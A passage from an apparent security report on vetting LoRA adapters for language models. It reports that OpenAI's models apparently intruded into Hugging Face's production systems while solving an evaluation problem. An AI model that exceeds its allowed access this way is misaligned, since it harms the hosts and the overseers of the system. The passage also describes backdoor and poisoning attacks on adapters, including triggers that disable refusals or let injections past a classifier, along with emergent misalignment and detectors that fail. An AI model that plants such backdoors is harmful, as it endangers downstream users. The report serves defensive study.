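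Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. On that day KIberblick, a German technology site, found that another distribution service, Ollama, was still offering one of the models and showed 173 downloads. The site identified the file without downloading it, by matching the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing to the one in Malspark's analysis. Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove copies from other hubs or users' computers.

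### The intrusion at Hugging Face itself

An attacker who could alter files on the hub would not need to impersonate anyone. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and it checked that its own software packages were clean. It also closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

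The intruders were AI models from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and that OpenAI described them as trying to solve an evaluation problem without malicious intent. Still, an intruder who could replace public models could affect everyone who downloads the latest version, including those who chose a trustworthy publisher. Users could detect a replacement by checking the download against a hash recorded before the intrusion and stored elsewhere.

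The investigation also showed one reason some operators want looser modules. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines.

### Downloads, victims and undetected backdoors

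The download figures above don't show how many victims there were, because one person or automated system can download a file many times, and a downloaded program may never run. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the article's title, but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads and that the number of affected users is the same or lower. The count was 2,428 on November 27, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives a later count of 2,807. The counts themselves can also be unreliable. HiddenLayer questioned the download figure for the fake Privacy Filter in an earlier version of its report.

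Evidence of actual harm is usually much scarcer. For the Qwen2 campaign, Antipov mentions nine machines, probably in one cluster, that started mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes later. That is far fewer than 32,000, although the researchers surely didn't see every affected server.

Malspark found five malicious repositories, or about one in 655,000 of those it scanned. According to Faisal, only 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files, and among those the rate is about one in 45,000. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how common backdoors are. The tool Malspark released checks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model, so it would not detect a model whose weights make it behave badly on a certain topic.

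None of the reports on these incidents describes an adapter whose altered weights secretly changed a model's behavior in real use. Researchers have built such adapters in the laboratory, so the threat is technically real. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. An administrator may notice the computing power used by mining software or the transfer of stolen data, but a backdoored adapter may leave no trace except a strange answer, which people could easily mistake for an ordinary error.

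### Models with their safeguards openly removed

Some publishers state what they have done to a model's safety training. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub held more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". "Abliterated" means that the part of the model's internal activity that controls refusal has been removed, a technique that builds on Arditi and colleagues' discovery. The 6,500 models are about 0.2% of the November total of public models. Publishers choose their own labels, so the count leaves out any altered models without one.

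Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It is less clear how the policy applies to a model that has only had its safeguards removed. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher advertised for offensive hacking. The same publisher still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the hub in November. That version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the publisher's own tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one of the tools for removing safeguards, argues that such a model simply answers questions and that its users don't necessarily have bad intentions.

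A careful reader won't mistake an openly altered model for the original, but such a model is a poor base for value modules because it has no strict default rules. If the company downloads one by mistake, removing the toxicologists' module may leave the public with a model that refuses almost nothing.

A stolen module that only loosens the restrictions on a public base model is of little use to a thief if the hub already has an unrestricted version of that model. The module is more valuable if it also adds expert knowledge, or if it gives access to a stronger model that the provider keeps on its own servers, though in the second case the thief needs access to the provider's service more than a copy of the file.

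Someone who wants a module with looser restrictions will often search among these altered models, and attackers seem to know this. All five repositories in Malspark's scan advertised uncensored or similar variants. KIberblick doesn't regard such models as malicious in general, but notes that they often come from someone other than the original developer, so the user has to trust both.

### What a valid signature does not prove

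A hash is useful only if the recorded value comes from a reliable place. If a publisher lists it beside the file, someone who takes over the account can replace both. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher keeps a private key $k$ secret and gives out a matching public key. To sign a file $f$ with hash $H(f)$, it computes

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(H(f))$$

and anyone with the public key can check that $s$ matches the file. An attacker who changes the file can't produce a valid new signature without the private key. OWASP recommends signatures and hashes to compensate for the weak provenance of published models.

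A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the file is safe. If an attacker had poisoned the data that the chemistry company's supplier used to train the toxicologists' module, the supplier would sign the module in good faith and the signature would be valid. The supplier could also sign in good faith, and validly, an adapter that has no effect or one that weakens refusals in biology as well as chemistry.

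The company also has to know whose key it is checking. An impostor can create a key and produce valid signatures under a name that resembles the supplier's, so the company should get the public key from the supplier's official website or a contract. If someone steals the real key, their files will pass the check until the supplier revokes the key and the company learns that it has been revoked.

Old modules with valid signatures are another problem. Suppose the supplier withdraws version 1 of a module because it leaks answers about biology, and then signs version 2. The signature on version 1 still passes verification, so an attacker who can make the company load the old file doesn't need to forge anything. The company therefore needs its own list of approved versions.

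The publisher should sign a list of the hashes of every file in the folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and template. A signature on the weights alone would not have protected against the altered chat templates in November. Even a signature on every file covers only the adapter, not the model that results from attaching it to a particular base.

### An intake procedure

An operator can do most of the following before anyone sends the adapter a prompt. The operator should work on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or access keys, since several of the 2026 attacks targeted those credentials.

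1. **Start from the maker.** Follow a link from the maker's official site instead of searching for the model's name. If the adapter comes from an unknown person, look at how long the account has been active and whether it explains how the file came about. Download counts and likes are poor evidence, as the fake Privacy Filter's place among the trending models shows.

2. **Accept only safe file formats.** Prefer safetensors and reject pickle files, which Rapid7, a security company, has found attackers using on Hugging Face to install remote access programs. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader also rejects a file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly, which prevents anyone from adding a hidden program at the end. If a pickle file is unavoidable, ThreatRoundup recommends PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default `weights_only=True` setting.

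3. **Refuse remote code.** Keep `trust_remote_code` off and the loading libraries up to date. An ordinary LoRA adapter consists of numbers and settings, so a Python file in its folder needs an explanation. If the system really can't work without the code, somebody has to read all of it first.

4. **Pin the version.** Record the commit and the SHA-256 hash of every file, and make the software request that commit instead of the latest one. Check the signature if there is one. Don't rely on the hub's virus scan, which KIberblick says covers only files under 2 gigabytes. Most adapters are smaller than that, but the files of a large base model often aren't.

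5. **Check the fit.** Compare the base model named in the configuration with the one in service, down to the minor version, and confirm the hash of the operator's own base model. Then calculate $N$ to find out whether the adapter does anything.

6. **Review the chat template and tokenizer files.** The simplest solution is to discard the ones that came with the adapter and use the base model's reviewed copies. If the adapter's maker trained it with a different template, a person should read that template in full and look for any text it adds to the conversation.

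7. **Write down the components.** For software in general, engineers call such an inventory a bill of materials, and OWASP recommends keeping one for AI systems too. For each module it should give the maker, commit, hashes, license, base model, template and any conversion steps, along with what the maker says about the training data.

8. **Store the approved files in a private mirror.** A mirror is the operator's own copy of the files it has accepted. Running systems should load from the mirror and never directly from the hub. The computer that fetches files may need to download from the hub but rarely to upload, so ThreatRoundup suggests blocking uploads, which would have cut off the route that the November campaign used for stolen data.

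At this point the company knows which files it has and that they fit its model, but not yet what the adapter will make the model do, so the files should stay out of service until they pass behavioral tests. Each new version has to go through the whole procedure again, even if the supplier's earlier versions were fine.

A private mirror protects the operator from changes on the hub, but it also keeps a bad file available after the hub has removed it. After the Malspark report, KIberblick told readers to search their servers, model caches and internal registries for the affected models, and to use hashes to find renamed copies. An operator with a complete inventory can do this in minutes, provided it has assigned someone to read the warnings.

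## What malicious adapters have been shown to do

An adapter can pass every intake check and still have a backdoor in its weights. Nobody has documented such an adapter in real use, so defenders have to rely on studies of adapters that researchers built themselves. In the four attacks below, the attacker wants an adapter that does its advertised job well and misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

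### Backdoors inside adapters that people want

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that people will download a model from a stranger if it is useful, even when well-known companies offer tested ones. Critics of backdoor research often doubt this. In their scenario, the attacker trains one adapter that contains only the backdoor, then merges it with useful adapters that other people have published. The merging needs no further training, so the attacker can infect many adapters with little more effort than infecting one. The attacker then uploads the results as new medical, coding or role-playing adapters.

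Liu and colleagues tried to make models answer harmful requests, respond with hostility or refuse to help. The table gives average results for one of the two versions of the attack that they recommend:

| Base model | Adapter's task | Score of clean adapter | Score of infected adapter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common-sense questions | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
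| Llama 3.1 8B | Coding | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Common-sense questions | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Coding | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

Llama scored 70.4% on the common-sense questions with no adapter, so even the infected adapter was a big improvement. The infected coding adapters lost more than a fifth of their score. Someone who had the original could notice the drop, but someone who had only the infected copy might think it was a mediocre adapter. For one type of Llama adapter, the common-sense score fell to about 75%, which the averages don't show.

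The attack worked less well on Mistral's common-sense adapters. Liu and colleagues used different triggers for the two models, so the triggers may be part of the reason. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack succeeded in about 97% of tests. The researchers warn that the results may not hold for kinds of bad behavior they didn't test.

Li and colleagues repeated the attack on two smaller models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98% to 99% of 99 harmful prompts before the merge and 9% to 10% after it. Its accuracy on an ordinary question-answering test fell by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that the attack works outside the lab that invented it.

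The other model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, had an even higher attack success rate, at 95% to 96%. But it had refused at most 2% of the prompts before the attack, and its refusal rate then rose slightly, to 4% or 5%. A defender needs the pre-attack refusal rate to judge how much the attack changed the model's behavior.

An attacker may instead want to copy one particular adapter, whose training data is often unavailable. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, show that the attacker can do without it. In their scenario, the attacker has only the published weights, settings and documentation, and republishes an altered copy. They tested this on six real adapters from public sites:

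| Adapter's job | Performance before | Performance after | Attack success rate | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | 93.1% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General chat (quality score) | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masking personal information | 95.7% | 96.3% | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical answers (quality score) | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |
| Russian satirical news (prediction error, lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.17 | 94.0% | 13.8% |
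| Writing database queries | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.5% | 25.8% |

When triggered, the safety judge approved malicious content, the masking adapter leaked personal details, and the medical adapter recommended a certain brand of medication. The last column gives the share of inputs without the trigger that still produced the attacker's behavior. Chen and colleagues report 50% to 70% fewer of these false activations on the first four adapters than with earlier methods.

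False activations give a defender some chance of noticing the backdoor. They were more common when the input resembled the trigger, so the medical adapter's 33.8% rate doesn't mean that a third of ordinary medical questions would activate the backdoor. The safety judge's backdoor is harder to notice because the clean version already made the same mistake on 4.7% of inputs, and the backdoor added only about two percentage points.

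Keeping training data private therefore doesn't stop someone from making a convincing malicious copy of an adapter. A downloader can detect such a copy by comparing its hash with one from the original maker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results are somewhat unpredictable because their method relies on another language model to generate examples, and that the method might work differently on adapters with unusually high ranks. At least four of the six adapters were made for Llama 2, a model from 2023.

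### Poisoned training data

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied an adapter that turns a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a security classifier that detects prompt injection. In the paper's scenario, an attacker trains the adapter and publishes it on a hub. Anyone who downloads it can inspect the weights but not the training data.

Lelle poisoned about 4% of an adapter's training examples. The resulting classifier approved all 60 injection attempts in the test set when they carried the trigger. It was right 95.7% of the time on the ordinary test, the same as an adapter trained on clean data. Both caught 91.7% of injection attempts that lacked the trigger.

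The attack was less reliable under other conditions. With less poisoned data, it worked only sometimes. It succeeded 53% of the time on average with lower-rank adapters and 79% with a different trigger. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, two of three adapters reached at least 90% success, but the third reached only 30%. The larger models in the study were not safer. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than on the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

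The main backdoor also responded to phrases other than its exact trigger. Its success rate was 96% with phrases that contained the trigger's most distinctive term, but only 17% with phrases of a similar form that lacked it. A defender who guesses the general form of a trigger may therefore miss the backdoor.

Lelle's experiment changed only the training data, so an honest supplier with a poisoned training set could produce the same classifier. If the chemistry company screened messages with that classifier, a visitor who knew the trigger could get an injection past it, even if every value module behind it was sound.

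*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, studies malicious adapters for models that generate images. An attacker publishes an attractive adapter on a sharing site such as Civitai, where popular ones can have hundreds of thousands of downloads. With the adapter installed, the model draws what users ask for unless the prompt contains a trigger, in which case it produces an image the attacker has chosen, such as an advertisement or propaganda.

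Lyu and colleagues wanted an adapter that would make an image model show an attacker's chosen subject in response to a trigger closely resembling an ordinary phrase. Training the adapter on poisoned data worked only about 5% of the time, because the small adapter couldn't learn to treat the two phrases differently. Their training method, MasqLoRA, raised the success rate to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL 1.0. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the images showed the attacker's subject.

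Normal images matched their prompts almost as well with the malicious adapter as with a benign one. On a standard measure of this match, the benign adapter scored 32.4 on the first model and the malicious one 31.4. On the second model, the scores were 32.6 and 32.0. Both base models are several years old, and the experiment doesn't concern refusals. A user is also more likely to notice an unexpected picture than a subtle error in medical advice. But the study shows that the problem extends beyond text.

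### Why a good task score doesn't rule out a backdoor

Suppose a share $q$ of the items in a test contain the trigger. If the adapter's accuracy is $A_n$ on normal items and $A_t$ on triggered ones, its measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)A_n + qA_t$$

An ordinary test contains no triggers, so it measures accuracy only on normal items, however badly the model does on triggered ones. Lelle's classifier scored 95.7% on normal items and got every triggered injection wrong.

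Testing an adapter with more ordinary questions helps only if some of them contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in one request out of 10,000, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen requests all lack it is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. A service that handles a million such requests would receive the trigger about 100 times. If the trigger is something only the attacker would write, random testing has almost no chance of finding it.

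Altered adapters can also pass a performance comparison with the original. Three of Chen and colleagues' six altered adapters performed better than the clean ones, so a rule that accepted any adapter performing at least as well as its predecessor would have let them through.

A poor task score can expose a clumsy attack. When Liu and colleagues trained useful adapters further on bad examples, the average common-sense score on Llama fell to 41.3%, below the base model's 70.4%. Task tests are therefore worth running, but a good score is evidence only that the adapter can do the task.

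### Broad changes in behavior without an attacker

An adapter can also cause harmful behavior that its maker didn't intend. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, needs no trigger, and a maker who tests the adapter only on its intended task may not notice it.

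Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, asked whether the small size of adapters might contribute to this broad misalignment. A small adapter may have too little capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. It might then be easier for training to strengthen a general "misaligned persona" that is already in the model and also writes insecure code.

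If so, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks, because a very low-rank adapter couldn't learn much, while a very high-rank one could learn just the coding task. Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, with three training runs for each, and found that misalignment peaked, on average, at a rank of about 50.

The evidence for that peak is fairly weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two of the test questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the explanation predicts little of it. Cundy mentions all these problems.

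*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found a different pattern in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Misalignment was highest at rank 1, at 10.4% of answers, and fell steadily to 1.3% at rank 64. In the paper's main comparison, an adapter trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a model with all its weights retrained on the same data. These results support the idea that limited capacity matters, but not that misalignment peaks at rank 50.

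The effect also doesn't appear in every model. In models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank Drake and Eberstadt tried. The training data also made a large difference. When they retrained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice, about 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% after retraining on good medical advice. Choosing a higher rank or avoiding adapters therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

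*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found that training on other harmful datasets produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the earlier insecure-code model. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause misalignment, which also occurred in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

Some findings depend on details of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result casts more doubt on the quick repair than on the original problem.

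The usual test for misalignment has eight questions, and another language model judges the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger one with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An operator therefore can't tell from one overall score what has gone wrong.

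For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which suggests that the bad answers cause the misalignment, not adapter training in general. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

This is relevant to the toxicologists' module even if nobody tampers with it. Accurate expert answers may be as harmless as the controls, but Tan and colleagues didn't test their modules for broad misalignment.

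A refusal test can miss this kind of change. Rao and colleagues ran a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because the model's harmful answers came mainly in response to harmless questions. The chemistry company should therefore also ask the model ordinary questions about subjects such as money and health, with and without the module, and compare the answers.

### From the laboratory to a real system

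*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates attacks that researchers build and measure under controlled conditions from confirmed incidents. The four backdoor papers all belong to the first group. Chen and colleagues themselves added the backdoors to real public adapters, so their results aren't evidence that the original makers did anything wrong.

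An attack success rate covers only the last step of a real attack. Roughly, the chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{load}) \times P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{load}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{load and trigger})$$

The success rates of 96% or 100% in these papers apply only after an operator has loaded a malicious adapter and the trigger has appeared. They don't measure how often either will happen.

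Liu and colleagues argue that people have a reason to download useful adapters and that trying one takes little effort. This is plausible, though they didn't test whether people would choose the infected versions. Few of the adapters in Aharon and colleagues' audit passed, so a malicious adapter that works as advertised could look like one of the better choices.

How much the need for a trigger protects an operator depends on who supplies the trigger. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who happens to mention the trigger, such as the name of a political candidate. An attacker who wants to reach strangers this way needs a common trigger, which is also easier for a tester to find. In a public service, however, the attacker can open an account and type the trigger, so the need for one gives the operator little protection. It gives more protection in a closed system that accepts requests only from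 a few trusted people, provided that they don't paste in documents written by outsiders.

Most of the language models in the four papers had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. The results for Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters give no reason to expect size alone to protect a model, but they don't show how the same attacks would work on much larger ones.

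Several related attacks also failed when Li and colleagues tried them on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that a backdoor planted in one or two languages could spread to more than ten others, usually with over 90% success, but Li and colleagues saw no spread in 24 tests. Another attack was supposed to make a model speak negatively about a subject, but the model became more positive. They also couldn't effectively plant a backdoor for software agents with an adapter and had to retrain all the weights.

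These failures are a reason to distrust a single impressive percentage, but they offer only limited reassurance about larger models. The original research on transfer between languages found stronger transfer in more capable models, so small models may have been too weak to show it.

The harm from a successful backdoor depends on the system around it. Matsuoka points out that a hidden behavior may have no effect if the model lacks the authority to act on it. In the chemistry assistant, a backdoored adapter could give the public answers about toxic agents, but it couldn't delete the company's files unless the software allowed it. An operator can limit that kind of damage by giving the model only the tools and access it needs, even without knowing whether an adapter is malicious.

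## Testing an adapter, and repairing or rejecting it

Once a toxicology adapter has passed the intake checks, the chemistry company can test how the model behaves with it. Quick tests should come first, because they rule out many unsuitable adapters before anyone spends time on harder tests.

### Comparing the model with and without the adapter

The basic test is to ask the base model the same questions with and without the adapter. For the toxicologists' module, the company needs questions about poisoning that the model should answer with the module attached, questions about biology and cybersecurity that it should still refuse, and ordinary questions that could reveal broad misalignment. The company can then compare each change with the limits it set in advance.

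Small tests give unreliable answers. If the model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ questions in each run, chance alone can change the measured rate by roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a refusal rate of 93% and 100 questions per run, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two runs is about seven percentage points, so the company couldn't tell whether the adapter had kept within a limit of five. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2.2 points. This calculation treats the two runs as independent, and asking the same questions both times usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

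Someone also has to read a sample of the answers, because an automatic safety classifier can mistake a broken adapter for a dangerous one. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested several kinds of altered adapter on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With one kind, the classifier marked many replies as unsafe, but the model was only repeating meaningless fragments.

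Testing only with harmful requests can also miss other kinds of damage. In the same study, a model with sound adapters complied with 11.2% of harmful requests on average. Adapters trained to favor harmful answers raised this to 26.6%, but adapters trained to favor unhelpful answers raised it only to 15.3%. An operator who ran only the harm test might have approved the adapters trained to favor unhelpful answers.

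None of these comparisons is likely to reveal a backdoor, since ordinary questions don't contain the trigger. Lelle trained 30 backdoored versions of the security classifier, in groups of three. The attack's average success rate ranged from 31% to 94% across the groups, with no matching drop in ordinary accuracy.

### Probing for unusual reactions

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try many phrases and look for one that has a strange effect. Lelle's behavioral detector puts each of about 20 phrases in front of 60 known injection attempts. A clean classifier should continue to reject the attempts whatever phrase comes first. If $r_p$ is the share that it approves after phrase $p$, and there are $m$ phrases, the main measure is

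$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

The gap is large when one phrase works much better than the rest. Lelle also uses the average alone, which rises when a backdoor responds to many phrases.

The detector had to separate the 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, both measures separated them perfectly, even without the exact trigger. When no phrase resembled it, the gap caught 25 of the 30 (83%) and the average caught 26 (87%), again with no false positives. The missed adapters all came from groups in which the trigger worked 56% of the time or less.

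The gap measure missed stronger backdoors when Lelle used a different trigger, made of common words. When the probes included no similar phrase, a clean adapter had a gap of 2.9 points and three backdoored ones had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1, although their triggers worked 67% to 90% of the time. The average flagged two of the three, and the last one was right at the cutoff.

The lack of false positives is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lelle set the cutoff at the highest score of the four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. Even if the four had been new adapters, their passing would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 53% ($1 - 0.05^{1/4}$) at the 95% confidence level. With 60 attempts per phrase, each mistake counts for 1.7 points, so two mistakes after the same phrase are enough to cross a cutoff of 2.5. A clean adapter in the experiment with the second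 trigger did cross it, with a gap of 3.1. An operator who copies the method should use several hundred requests per phrase and at least a few dozen clean adapters.

The same cutoff gave the right result for seven adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and four on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, though each group had only one clean adapter. On Llama, the strongest backdoors also responded to a nonsense phrase that Lelle included as a harmless control. The two model families had learned to react to different parts of the same trigger, so a set of probes that works for one base model may work badly for another.

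To adapt the method to the toxicologists' module, the company could put phrases in front of biology requests that the module should refuse, then look for a phrase that makes it answer. The phrases should cover several languages, topics and writing styles. Testing 200 phrases on 100 requests would produce 20,000 replies to score, so it makes sense to run this test only on adapters that have passed the ordinary comparison.

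Some published scanners don't suit this job. BAIT looks for a specific text that a backdoor makes the model produce. Li and colleagues explain that it doesn't apply to backdoors that turn off refusals, because the harmful answer is different for each request. Those backdoors are probably the most worrying ones for an operator of value modules.

Older detection methods can give the opposite of the right answer. STRIP, for example, mixes harmless text into an input and treats a model that stays unusually certain as suspicious. When Lelle tried it on six adapters, the models with clean adapters stayed more certain, so STRIP ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Before relying on a detector, an operator should test it on adapters already known to be clean or backdoored.

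### Statistics on the weights

Examining the weights is quick and doesn't require guessing a trigger. Lelle's weight statistic takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. Most of the effort goes into making enough clean and backdoored adapters to calibrate it.

Researchers usually report the quality of such a detector as its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that always scores the clean adapter higher has an AUC of 0.

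For each matrix $\ell$ that the adapter changes, with $d_\ell$ rows and $k_\ell$ columns, Lelle computes the size of the change relative to the size of the matrix:

$$n_\ell = \frac{\lVert B_\ell A_\ell \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_\ell k_\ell}}$$

The suspicion score is the standard deviation of $n_\ell$ across all 196 matrices. It is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. These are the results, with scores in millionths:

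| Base model | Scores of clean adapters | Scores of backdoored adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 102.4 to 105.2 | 106.2 to 111.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8 to 63.2 | 57.3 to 64.2 | 0.65 |

On the smaller model, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, though the narrowest gap was only about 1%. The statistic also detected all six backdoored adapters that one or both behavioral measures had missed. On the larger model, the poisoned data raised the average score by about 0.5 millionths, while the clean adapters' scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 millionths. The random seed for each training run affected the score more than the backdoor did. Lelle tried 19 statistics of this kind at 7 billion parameters. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and detected 9 of 19 backdoored adapters with no false positives.

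The cutoff didn't carry over to other ranks either. The rank-16 cutoff caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean and backdoored adapter at rank 32. An operator can read the rank in the configuration file, but would need clean adapters of the same rank to set a new cutoff.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The method reduces each adapter to 20 numbers describing the size and shape of its changes to four matrices in one layer. A simple statistical model then combines these numbers into a score. The method correctly classified every test adapter for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B (50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each).

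Both results can be true because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested detection under much easier conditions. They trained a separate detector for each base model, on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, whereas Lelle had four clean adapters for each main comparison. Their test adapters also had the same two types of trigger, range of poisoning rates and rank as their training adapters, so the detector only had to recognize new examples of the kinds of attack used in training.

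The two studies also used different backdoors. Those in the 20-number study taught the model to produce a fixed output, which may leave a simple, strong pattern in the weights. Lelle's backdoor only switched one of the classifier's two normal answers to the other. The findings also differ on what to measure. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues learned little from the size of the weight changes and more from their shape, such as how concentrated they were in a single direction. Lelle found size useful at 1.5 billion parameters and most measures of concentration nearly useless.

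The 20-number detector's developers didn't test it on models with 7 billion parameters, so whether it fails at that size is unknown. They also assumed that the attacker wouldn't try to avoid detection. A detector that examines one late layer must be recalibrated for a module that changes a different layer, as Tan and colleagues' single-block modules might.

Larger collections of examples may help. Li and colleagues describe PEFTGuard, a detector whose developers built a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several attacks and base models. It detected backdoors in that collection nearly perfectly, and it recognized some kinds of attack and adapter missing from its training. *Z-PEFT* (2026) focuses on unknown attacks, training a detector on known clean and backdoored adapters to recognize other types of attack. This is closer to an operator's situation, since a real attacker can choose a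 new method.

A detector can fail completely on adapters altered by a method it wasn't trained on. On 11 test adapters, Paul's detector perfectly separated sound adapters from altered ones. But when Paul tested a detector trained on one method against adapters altered by a second, the AUC was 0.00, because it scored every adapter made with the second method as healthier than every one made with the first. The second method's adapters made the model repeat fragments, so a person reading a few replies would have rejected them immediately. Across 24 of the other adapters, higher detector scores tended to go with more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

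### Reading what an adapter learned

A suspicion score doesn't tell an operator what is wrong. Some researchers are therefore trying to extract a description of the adapter from its weights. They first have to deal with the fact that very different files can produce the same change. For any invertible matrix $G$ of the right size,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$$

so someone can replace $B$ with $BG$ and $A$ with $G^{-1}A$ without affecting the model. The file's hash changes, and so does any statistic that looks at $A$ and $B$ separately. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid the problem by converting every version into the same standard form before a neural network reads it.

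The network's predictions of adapters' scores on a set of science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the real scores, although all the adapters were for one base model and one task. It was much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text, with an AUC of 0.61. The network might help an operator search a large collection for a good adapter, but Han and colleagues didn't test it on backdoors.

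Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to describe its own changes. They made thousands of small adapters that each make a model talk about a certain topic when it receives a secret trigger. They then trained another adapter on 4,660 of these, together with the correct topics. When someone adds this interpreting adapter to a model that already has a suspect adapter, and asks the model what topic it was trained on, the model should name the hidden topic.

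A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an interpreting adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the right topic on 100 adapters it hadn't seen. Without the interpreting adapter, it scored 1.21 when asked directly and 1.38 after 20 general questions. With it, the model scored 4.66 and 4.58 on two types of trigger that were absent from the training data. A defender can use this method to learn what a trigger does without having to find it, which is a big advantage over probing.

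The method couldn't find the trigger itself. A version trained to name the triggers got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that this may be a harder problem, because the weights only need to detect a trigger, not store it in a form that the model can repeat.

The interpreting adapter also worked only on the kind of change it had learned to describe. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at describing adapters trained on news stories, hardly better than the 1.00 from asking without it. The chemistry company would therefore need an interpreting adapter trained on hidden changes in refusal, for its own base model, and would first have to make thousands of example adapters. That may be worthwhile for a hub or a large provider, but a company with a few modules would find it easier to train a replacement module itself.

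### How many alarms are real

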